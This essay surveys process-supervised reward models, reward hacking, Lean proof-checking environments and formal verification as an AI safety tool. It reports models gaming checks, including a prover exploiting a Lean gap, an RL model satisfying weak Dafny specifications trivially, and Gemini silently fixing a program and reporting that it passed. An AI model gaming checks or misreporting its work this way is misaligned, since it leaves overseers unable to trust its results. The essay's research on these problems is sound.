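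The team used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems that Hendrycks and others had released in 2021. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step per line. Human graders marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but did not help, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution. For about 95% of the labels, the graders stopped labeling a solution at the first bad step.

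OpenAI tested the graders on 30 problems and accepted only those who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. It mostly showed them wrong solutions that its current reward model had rated highly, because the model had missed a mistake in each one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with five steps, each 95% likely to be right, scores 0.77. One with three steps at 99%, 95% and 40% scores only 0.38, because a single doubtful step sharply lowers the total score.

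To test the reward models, the team generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and had each reward model pick the best one. It also used 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each. A simple alternative to using a reward model was to take the most common answer.

| How the solution was chosen | MATH problems solved | Recent exam questions solved |
|---|---|---|
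| Reward model trained on steps | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Most common answer | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The exams came out after OpenAI had collected the model's training text, so memorised answers can't explain the results in the second column. The two reward models learned from different solutions, but the outcome-supervised one had roughly ten times as many. In a smaller experiment, the team trained both kinds on the same solutions, and process supervision still did better at every amount of data. The labels in that experiment came from the large reward model, not from people.

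### The claim of a negative alignment tax

In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI said that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics. It argued that the method was safer because it rewards reasoning that people have approved and can follow. Since the method also produced more correct answers, companies would have a commercial reason to adopt it. OpenAI released the labels to encourage further research, and Lightman and colleagues specifically hoped for research on alignment.

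A negative alignment tax is also a capabilities externality. OpenAI counted the extra performance as a benefit because it would help a safer method spread, while Hendrycks and Mazeika would count it as a possible drawback.

The results strongly support the claim about performance, but Lightman and colleagues did not measure the gain in safety. They used the step labels only to choose among solutions a model had already written, not to train that model, so they could not see whether its reasoning became easier to follow or less deceptive. OpenAI also acknowledged that nobody knew how far the results would carry over to other subjects.

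### The 500 problems left over

MATH originally had 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. As the project grew, graders were labelling several solutions to the same training problems, and the team worried that the reward model would fit those problems too closely. The team therefore moved 4,500 of the test problems into the training set and kept the other 500, chosen at random, for testing.

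Other developers adopted the remaining 500 as a benchmark, usually called MATH-500. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used it to test its R1 reasoning model in 2025. Anyone who trains on PRM800K needs a smaller test like this, because 90% of the original test problems are in the training data. The smaller test is less precise. For a model that solves 78% of problems, the 95% margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points with 500 problems, compared with 1.1 with 5,000.

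Newer models soon surpassed the 2023 result. DeepSeek trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on solutions written by R1, and it solved 83.9% of the 500 problems with one attempt each. OpenAI's GPT-4-based system had solved 78.2%, choosing among 1,860 attempts per problem. Some of the newer model's score could come from contamination, because people discuss MATH problems online, but DeepSeek also reported large gains on other mathematics tests.

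### Why DeepSeek rewarded answers instead

PRM800K seems to have contributed little to that progress. DeepSeek trained R1 on mathematics and coding problems with a verifiable reward, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. An outside researcher told Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), that almost all reinforcement learning on language models that year might have been inspired by R1.

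DeepSeek's team had also tried step-level rewards, and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. The team found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct. Labels from AI models might not be good enough, and human labels were too slow to collect in large numbers. The team also wrote that a learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process. It agreed that such models were good at picking the best of several solutions, as Lightman and colleagues had tested, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the advantages were small compared with the extra computation.

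So the alignment tax that OpenAI had called negative was positive for a developer who wanted to train a reasoning model at scale. OpenAI had also hoped to make models safer by rewarding reasoning that people endorsed. That benefit was lost with R1, whose developers deliberately left its reasoning unconstrained so that it could find strategies people would not have shown it.

Researchers also had a cheap substitute for human step labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes how projects such as Math-Shepherd estimate whether a step is right by having a model finish the solution many times from that point. If six of eight attempts reach the correct answer after step three, but only one of eight does after step four, step four probably contains a mistake. However, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that existing reward models trained on these estimates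 typically failed on problems harder than those in MATH and GSM8K.

PRM800K probably helped academic researchers start work on step-level reward models sooner, since few of them could have paid for 800,000 expert labels. It is much harder to tell whether the labels helped OpenAI build its own reasoning models, because the company does not publish what it trains on. Any such benefit would have come from collecting the data rather than publishing it, since OpenAI had the labels either way.

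### Step-level rewards in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept trying to make step-level rewards work in reinforcement learning. *Stop Summation* (2025) attributes reward hacking mainly to the usual practice of summing the rewards for all the steps. A solution with ten steps scored 0.9 and one scored 0.1 has a total of 9.1, which hides the bad step. *Stop Summation* proposes using the lowest score instead, which here is 0.1.

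In a write-up of the same project, Cheng, Li and colleagues reported that a Qwen model with seven billion parameters averaged 49.3% accuracy with step-level rewards alone, 48.3% with answer checking alone, and 53.3% with both. Checking the answers to only a tenth of the problems was enough to keep reward hacking under control. The higher combined score suggests that step labels can still improve accuracy when answers are also checked, although the experiment used a small model and provides little evidence about training at the largest companies.

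According to *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), most reinforcement learning for reasoning still based rewards on final answers in January 2026. The team, led from Tencent's AI lab, wanted to give a model credit for the correct part of a solution that later goes wrong, but noted that step-level scores are often noisy. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns of reward hacking and uses a separate verifier to control when step-level rewards apply.

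Other projects have applied the method beyond mathematics, as OpenAI had hoped. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a reward model for systems that look up information. The model judges both the logic of each step and whether the retrieved text supports it. *BioPRM* (2026) describes a reward model that checks the steps of biological laboratory protocols. Both projects were built to catch errors, and they don't test whether the method makes a model's aims safer.

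The most direct way to address reward hacking is to replace the learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checking each step with a program, which needs no step labels and is harder to fool than a learned judge. Other researchers have begun to train step-checkers with formal verification tools instead of human labels. A proof assistant is stricter still, because it accepts a step only if it follows by logical rules.

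## Proof-checking environments and how far the skill they train spreads

A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, that checks every step of a formally written proof. It can grade a model's reasoning automatically, and it is much harder to game than a set of tests. Some safety researchers want to publish training environments built on proof assistants because they expect provably correct software to help defenders more than attackers. The risk of publishing them depends largely on whether practice at formal proof also makes models much better at ordinary programming and reasoning, which would speed up AI in general. In the experiments so far, most of the gains outside formal proof have been small.

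### One theorem, from statement to reward

Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, prove a short theorem about the one-time pad, a simple method of encryption. The message is a single bit, and so is the key. A function called `enc` returns true if the two differ and false if they are the same. The theorem is that encrypting a message twice with the same key gives back the message. With the variables renamed, the statement looks like this:

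```
theorem roundtrip (msg key : Bool) :
    enc (enc msg key) key = msg
```

`Bool` means each variable is either true or false. The environment fixes this text, and the model writes only the proof that follows it.

Suppose the model first tries `rfl`, which has Lean compute both sides and check that they match. This fails because Lean can't finish the computation without values for the message and the key. Next it tries `cases msg <;> rfl`, which treats a true message and a false one separately. The key still has no value, so this fails too. Then it tries `cases msg <;> cases key <;> rfl`, which splits the problem into four cases and computes each one. If the message and key are both true, for example, the first encryption gives false and the second gives true again. The other three cases also work.

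Commands like `cases` build a complete record of the argument, called a proof term. Lean's kernel, a program of about 8,000 lines, checks whether this record proves the statement. The result doesn't depend on how the model found the proof, so the model can use any search method. The environment gives the third attempt a reward of 1 and the others 0. Training then continues as it did for the Python problem in the first section.

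The Python function only had to be right for three numbers, but this proof covers every possible message and key. A proof can cover infinitely many cases, so a model can't pass by handling only the examples a tester chose.

A model can still exploit the software around the kernel. Lean has a placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`, and an environment has to reject any attempt that uses it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which was trained with feedback from Lean, found a less obvious gap. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, an online discussion started by GasStationManager (2025), participants examined a "proof" containing `apply?`, a command that searches for a useful theorem but had left the step unproved. Jason Rute, a participant, blamed the developers for trusting Lean's front end too much. If Lean drops an unproved theorem from the compiled file, the kernel reports no errors because it has nothing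 to check.

GasStationManager suggested adding false theorems to the training set, so that a "proof" of one would expose a faulty checker. Rute wanted a stricter checker that compares the theorem before and after the attempt and lists the axioms the proof relies on. Lean's developers now offer a tool called Comparator that runs such checks.

### Where the problems come from

Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, contained 266,437 theorems in March 2026. Developers can get many more problems by having a model translate ordinary maths into Lean. They need only the statements, because Lean can check a proof without a reference proof. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) obtained 520,000 formal statements from NuminaMath, a collection of maths problems, and 370,000 from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition maths. Other public data brought the total to about 1.52 million.

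The loop then needs very little human work. A model tries to prove the statements, Lean checks the attempts, and the developers train the model on the results before it tries again. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a version that also uses Lean's feedback on individual steps as a reward.

A translated statement doesn't always mean the same thing as the original problem, but it is still a good exercise if it is true and fairly hard. False statements waste attempts, so some developers also have a model look for disproofs. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek filtered the problems for an early prover this way.

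### Programs need specifications

Mistranslation matters much more for software. A proof about a program shows only that the program meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must do. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

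Real programs also raise problems that textbook maths does not. A computer stores most whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, so a proof that a program adds correctly may have to show that the total never gets too large to fit. Dafny and Verus, two systems for writing verified programs, leave much of the routine logic to automatic solvers. Lean gives the prover more control but usually requires more work.

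VERINA, which Ye and colleagues released in 2025, has 189 programming tasks in Lean. It separately tests whether a model can write the program, the specification and the proof. The best model at the time wrote a valid proof for fewer than 5% of the tasks in one attempt. CLEVER, which Thakur and colleagues released the same year, has 161 tasks and hides the reference specification. The model has to write its own specification and prove that it is equivalent to the hidden one, then write a program and prove that it is correct. This stops a model from making the task easier by writing a specification that is too weak.

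*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) compares how well models write programs together with proofs that they are correct ("vericoding") in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Counting a task as solved if at least one of the tested models solved it, the models solved 82.2% of the Dafny tasks, 44.2% of the Verus tasks and 26.8% of the Lean tasks. The paper suggests that Lean's score was low mostly because models had trained on mathematical theorems and not on verifying code. If this is right, skill at proving theorems did not carry over well even to proving programs correct in the same language. The models also received Lean's feedback only five times per task, which may explain part of the gap.

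These benchmarks did not stay hard for long. In October 2026 Ganguly and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, reported results from EasyProver, a system that lets Anthropic's Fable 5 model divide a theorem into parts and hand them to fresh copies of itself, sometimes more than 300 in one run. Without any extra training, it settled all 189 VERINA tasks by proving either the statement or its opposite. It also settled 597 of 600 tasks in NTP4VC, a set drawn from industrial software.

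The team then built a harder set, AEGIS. A model writes Rust programs that solve programming puzzles, a translator converts them into Lean, and another agent writes statements about what the programs do. This produced 2,045 programs and 11,533 candidate statements without expert labelling. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, with up to 30 minutes for each. The agent writes some false statements on purpose, so EasyProver may have been able to prove or disprove more than that. Ganguly and colleagues propose using the tasks as a benchmark and as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning, but they have tried them only as a benchmark.

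### Max Tan's training runs

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT thesis, Tan (2026) trained models on verified code and found that weak specifications can ruin the reward. Tan first trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 Dafny tasks and tested it on 265 others. A program earned 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it failed or changed the specification. The average reward on the test tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

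Much of this improvement came from exploiting loopholes in the tasks. One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the answer not be negative, so the model returned zero. Another was to calculate the remaining area of a farm, but it supplied a helper function that did the calculation, so the model called that function. Dafny correctly accepted both programs because they met their specifications.

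Tan then filtered the 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark by having Claude Opus 4.5 rate how hard they were, how faithful their specifications were and how much of the answer they gave away. 1,149 tasks passed. In training on these tasks, average test reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097.

The cleaner tasks made success rarer, so more groups of attempts all got the same score and taught the model nothing. If a model passes a task with probability $p$, the chance that $K$ independent attempts include at least one pass and one failure is

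$$1-p^K-(1-p)^K$$

With eight attempts, this is about 99% for a task the model passes half the time, but only 15% for one it passes 2% of the time.

Next, Tan trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, showing it Dafny's error messages and allowing up to four attempts at each task. The share of test tasks it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Tan compares this with the 9.7% from the earlier run, but acknowledges that the model, the reward and the number of attempts all differed. The rise from 5.4% is better evidence that the training worked. In the logged test runs, only three of the 90 successes followed a failed attempt, so the model mostly learned to write better first drafts and rarely used the error messages to repair a program.

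### Tests outside formal proof

All of these results are for verified code, where transfer is easiest to find. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) describes a model that invents its own specifications and learns from the programs that pass the checker. After training on one set of Verus tasks, it solved 25.3% of a verified version of MBPP, Austin and colleagues' set of short Python problems, compared with 11.0% for a simpler training method. But someone deciding whether to release a proof environment also needs to know how training on it affects ordinary skills.

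Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *From Informal to Formal*. They assembled about 14,000 training exercises in five formal languages, including Lean and Dafny. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on one of two general datasets, UltraChat or Tülu 3, with and without these exercises. The table gives the percentage of questions each version answered correctly.

| Test | UltraChat | UltraChat + formal | Tülu 3 | Tülu 3 + formal |
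|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 17.5 | 16.2 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 61.3 | 62.3 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| BBH (general reasoning) | 62.6 | 62.1 | 62.5 | 63.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 19.5 | 31.7 | 64.0 | 64.6 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 36.4 | 35.2 | 48.8 | 49.4 |

The only large change is the 12-point rise on HumanEval, or 20 of its 164 problems. The average of the other four UltraChat scores fell by half a point. Tülu 3 already includes a good deal of programming, and adding formal exercises to it raised the HumanEval score by just one problem. The formal exercises may have helped because they resemble programming, which the UltraChat model had practiced little. Cao and colleagues did not try adding the same amount of ordinary code, so we can't tell from their results whether formal proof helps more than ordinary code would.

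In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used two formal tools, Z3 and Isabelle, to label 40,000 steps in logic and school-level maths. They trained two models on the labels to check reasoning, and both became better at telling good steps from bad in solutions written in ordinary language. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the Llama model's score rose from 67.4 to 77.3 and the Qwen model's from 75.9 to 85.8.

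This helped much less with getting the right answer. When the models chose the best of seven solutions, average maths accuracy rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% with Qwen, though Llama's result on MATH fell slightly. The untrained models had no practice at checking steps, so some of these small gains may come from learning that task rather than from the formal labels.

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *LeanPRM*. They had Claude models write proofs in which each sentence of ordinary language came with a matching line of Lean. Lean checked the lines, and the results became labels for the sentences. The team then trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on these labels to check the ordinary-language version. The model's score on Hard2Verify, an outside test of proof checking, rose from 37.1 to 72.8. The same model trained on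 PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of human labels for solution steps, reached 63.1. But on ProcessBench, which has shorter solutions like those in PRM800K, the Lean labels raised the score only from 74.3 to 74.9, while the human labels raised it to 83.0.

This is good evidence that Lean can replace some expensive human labelling, but it is not evidence that skill at writing formal proofs spreads, because the trained model never read or wrote any Lean. The labels also contained errors. The most common reason for marking a step wrong was an unjustified assumption, and when another AI model reviewed 30 of those steps, it rated 13 as sound. The team also did not compare Lean's labels with an AI judge's labels on the same proofs, so part of the gain may come from the proofs themselves.

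Even so, labelling may be the more likely way for proof assistants to improve general reasoning. A lab could use a checker like this to reward arguments in ordinary language, which people request from models far more often than formal proofs. The practical benefit is modest so far. Choosing from 16 attempts at olympiad problems, the checker picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for picking at random.

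Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also trained another copy of the model to solve maths problems. Its accuracy at solving them rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its score for checking proofs on the team's own benchmark barely changed, from 48.2 to 48.3. Similarly, *FormalRewardBench* (2026) reports that general training in judging answers helped more with judging formal proofs than specialised training did.

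*Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) is more encouraging about transfer. It compares a model trained to mix formal logic checks into its written reasoning with one trained to reason in ordinary language alone. The model with formal checks did better in all three categories of task, with 500 questions sampled from each domain. However, that model uses the checks while reasoning, so it may have done better because it could consult a checker, not because its own reasoning had improved.

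Researchers have studied ordinary maths training more thoroughly, and its effects on other skills vary widely. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning on maths raised one model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 29.4% to 35.3%, but another's only from 30.5% to 30.8%. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that gains from reinforcement learning can vanish in fields that need a different kind of reasoning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* covers more than 20 models, and most of those that excelled at maths improved little on other tasks. Training a model on its own attempts transferred better than training it to imitate other solutions. Cao and colleagues used imitation, so reinforcement learning in Lean might spread further than their results suggest.

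The most useful experiment still seems to be unpublished. It would involve training three copies of a strong general model, one in Lean, one on ordinary maths and one on ordinary code, with the same computing power for each. Comparing them on tasks such as software repair would show whether training on formal proof has an effect of its own. The leading AI companies may have run such tests internally.

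### General models as provers

Transfer in the other direction, from general models to proof-writing, is much easier to find. *Numina-Lean-Agent* uses a general coding agent to write Lean proofs, and switching to a better underlying model was enough to improve its results. EasyProver also used a general model, and it proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition maths problems. In May 2025, the discussion about Lean had been about specialised provers such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

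General models have since gone well beyond competition problems. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), Anthropic describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which it had published that September. Dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher, working from a human proof from the 1990s.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof's 17 million lines of Lean as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

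These results make it less likely that a public proof environment would give a leading lab a skill it lacked, but they don't show how the models acquired the skill. Anthropic may have trained Claude heavily on Lean, and "off-the-shelf" means only that the people using the model didn't train it further. Success at formal proof also can't be inferred from ordinary maths scores, or vice versa. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that getting more final answers right doesn't by itself show that a model can write formal proofs.

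### Who pays for formal mathematics

Two start-ups have made formal mathematics central to their plans. Harmonic's founders expect mathematical ability to carry over to science and engineering, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*. Carina Hong of Axiom Math went further in an interview with Latent Space, arguing that artificial general intelligence requires models that can verify what they generate.

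The founders have a commercial interest in believing that the skill spreads, and the published experiments support that belief only weakly. But the belief can bring money into the field even if it is wrong. AI labs also buy training environments from outside suppliers, and proof tasks with an automatic checker suit that market well.

Public and charitable money supports similar work. Renaissance Philanthropy manages the AI for Math Fund, whose founding donor is the trading firm XTX Markets. The fund paid for *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), a project to make formal proving more efficient. DARPA, the US military's research agency, partly funded *LeanPRM*. Two of that paper's authors also had a grant from the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute funds. So money meant for alignment helped produce a dataset that other developers could use to train better reasoners.

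With this much investment, another public set of maths theorems would probably make little difference to the leading labs, which can already translate ordinary problems into formal statements by the hundred thousand. Good software specifications are scarcer. Tan found that about half the tasks in an existing benchmark failed the filter. A carefully checked set could help people build safer software, and it could also give a lab a coding reward that is harder to cheat. That advantage may not last, because AEGIS already generates specifications without expert labour and a lab could build a similar system.

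## Does skill in formal proof help defence more than attack?

Safety researchers who see proof environments as an example of differential progress rely on four claims:

1. A proof is cheap to check even when a stronger mind wrote it, so people can rely on work they could not have done themselves.
2. Verified software is free of whole classes of flaws, which helps defenders more than attackers.
3. Skill at proof adds little to a model's dangerous abilities.
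4. Developers would invest too little in this skill without outside help.

Until recently there was little practical evidence about any of this. In autumn 2026, AI models wrote machine-checked proofs about the code behind the messaging app Signal and the code in 123 open-source libraries. The same year, AI models found mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods, including some that protect the internet.

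### Checking a proof without understanding it

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue the boldest version of the case in *Provably safe systems*. They call mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), because even a superintelligent system can't prove a falsehood. People don't have to trust such a system, or understand how it works, if a simple program can check its proofs.

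This is possible because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. A proof is a string of symbols, and even with an alphabet of only two symbols, there are $2^{40}$ strings of length 40, or about 1.1 trillion. A prover has to search through these, while a checker reads just one. The checker for Metamath, an older proof system, takes only 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro add that the search becomes far easier if AI can split a theorem into parts. Splitting a proof of length 40 into two of length 20 reduces the search to $2^{20}+2^{20}$ strings, or about 2.1 million.

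*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) applies this idea to supervising models that write faster than people can read. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is long and intricate, but the theorem takes one line: no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. If a model proves this in Lean, a person only has to check that the Lean statement means the same as that line.

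Checking a result without a proof assistant can take far longer than discovering it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model took a week to find a faster theoretical attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident in the result. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an outside researcher's assessment, calls checking the new bottleneck. Proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, can help, but their value depends on how the theorem is worded, which often takes a human expert to judge.

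Proof checkers have faults too. The worst kind lets someone prove a false statement, and the resulting contradiction can then be used to prove anything. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, mentions that Lean has had a fault of this kind. Two proof engineers looked at the public records of Agda, another proof assistant, and found 74 closed reports of such faults and nine still open.

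Xena recommends running further tests on any Lean code that an AI model has written. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and a month later nobody had run those tests systematically. Three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. The retractions are very weak evidence in Lean's favour, because there are so few of them.

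These faults look fixable. On an AI safety forum, one Lean user argued that Lean's developers had simply not prioritised resistance to a hostile prover. The user writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that a model can't tamper with them.

### What a specification can leave out

It is harder to make sure that a statement says what people meant. Miranda concedes that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. Even a simple security requirement shows the difficulty. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. For a login program $P$ and any input $x$, one might write

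$$\forall x\ \big(\mathrm{grants}(P,x)\rightarrow\mathrm{valid}(x)\big)$$

This means that whenever $P$ grants access, the input contained a valid username and password. A program that locks everybody out would satisfy this requirement. So would a program that admits a thief with a stolen password, or one that takes slightly longer to reject some passwords than others and so leaks information about the right one. An engineer can add conditions to exclude the first and third programs, but only if somebody thinks to include them.

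Each condition also makes the specification longer. To rule out faults in the compiler or the chip, engineers have to describe the compiler and the chip formally too, and reviewing that description can become as hard as reviewing the program. Miranda's example works so well partly because Fermat's Last Theorem takes unusually few words to state, while the full requirements for a web browser would be far longer.

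A model may also check a different program from the one it was given. The two proof engineers asked an early version of Google's Gemini to write a test for a sorting program with a deliberate mistake in it. Gemini corrected the mistake while copying out the program, tested the corrected version and reported that it had passed. A model that translates a program into Lean could do the same, and the proof would then apply to the corrected version rather than the program people run. Engineers can guard against this by running the original and the translation on the same inputs and comparing the results.

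The British government's research funder ARIA is working on this problem in its Safeguarded AI programme. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, what people have to trust will mainly be the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore pays for tools that help people write and audit them, for example by pointing out unusual cases and hidden assumptions. If those tools work, a small team could supervise many AI agents. Without them, easy proof-checking mostly moves the human work from reading proofs to reading specifications.

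### Verified software under attack

An attacker needs to find only one mistake in a program, while a defender has to fix them all. Testing is a poor solution because it finds mistakes one at a time. But if a program provably never writes outside its own memory, no attacker can find an input that makes it do so.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach). DARPA's HACMS programme tested verified components, including seL4. According to Ammann, the components withstood sustained attempts by testers to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA has some stake in that judgement. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with David Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI programme, mentions that the leader of HACMS was about to become ARIA's chief executive. Still,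 the result is direct evidence that verified software can resist skilled attackers outside the laboratory.

For a long time the obstacle was the effort required. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that it took "gargantuan effort" to build and verify systems such as seL4, and larger systems were harder still. AI has quickly reduced that effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The proofs are about compiled code, the instructions a processor runs, so a compiler mistake can't invalidate them. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) adds that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make them fail. Even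 after this testing, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, far more than anyone could read.

Google DeepMind did something similar for Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the app's core cryptographic protections, again down to machine instructions.

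Attackers can use the same methods to some extent. When a proof fails because the program is unsafe, the failure can reveal a bug that an attacker could exploit. But this advantage ends once the maintainers have fixed the bug and completed the proof, because even a better prover won't then find another flaw of that kind. The risk lasts longest for software that nobody maintains or whose users don't install the fix.

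Attackers can also exploit what a proof doesn't cover. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that people have hacked formally verified systems by interfering with the physical hardware. A proof that a program is secure also doesn't show that it can't harm the systems it connects to. One forum commenter gave the example of a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To rule that out, the proof would have to cover the server too. For these reasons, some advocates of formal methods in AI security treat verification as one layer of defence among several.

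### Drones, DNA and neural networks

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proof to cover much more than software. In their plan, DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without a proof that doing so was safe. Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier either proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

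Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the verification guaranteed only that the program was free of internal bugs. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

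Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 a leading team simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

A commenter replied that this misrepresents Dalrymple and colleagues, who also proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. The reply is partly right. Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine rejects every sequence on a list, because that is mostly a claim about software. But the guarantee would give no protection against a dangerous sequence missing from the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest keeping a machine's risk of harmful use below a set limit, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that proposal.

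Proving properties of neural networks is also hard. Tegmark and Omohundro agree that the networks are probably too messy to verify, and hope that AI can translate what a network has learned into ordinary code. They admit that this might take AGI, which some researchers think would be too late. In a 2024 study of toy networks, the computation needed for a proof grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width would require nearly eight times as much. One proof engineer who promotes formal methods for AI security regards this finding as close to a negative result.

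A more practical plan is to leave the network unverified and check what it produces. The model writes a program and a proof, and a gatekeeper runs the program only if the proof is valid. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. The speaker argues that a developer that built only such tools could not compete with developers of general AI.

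ARIA has also lowered its hopes for gatekeepers. In its original thesis, published in early 2024, it aimed to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In a later version, Ammann judges that timely international agreement has become less likely, and emphasises making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. That goal is more modest and much better supported. Verified software can protect people from AI-assisted break-ins whatever the AI's aims are, but it doesn't improve those aims.

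### Mathematical skill in attack

Dalrymple and colleagues had good reason to expect an AI prover to be fairly harmless. They imagined a system trained only on mathematics and computer science that could only send proofs to a checker and add to a library of theorems. It would have little information about the outside world and no practice in influencing it.

Few people are building specialised provers. ARIA dropped its plan to pay for specialised models, and the agents that verified Signal's protections run on Gemini, a general model. General models already contain information about people, networks and weapons, so what matters is how much danger better mathematical skill adds. It probably adds little to the danger of biological weapons, which depends much more on laboratory skill. It matters more for cryptography, whose security rests on mathematics.

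HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for confirming who sent a message or file. It was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much faster way to break it. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of breaking it from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery put no one at risk.

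*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* calls it particularly concerning that the model needed no fundamentally new mathematics and instead applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, depends on a handful of problems that people believe are hard. Few experts have worked on these problems, so AI could find many more weaknesses in them.

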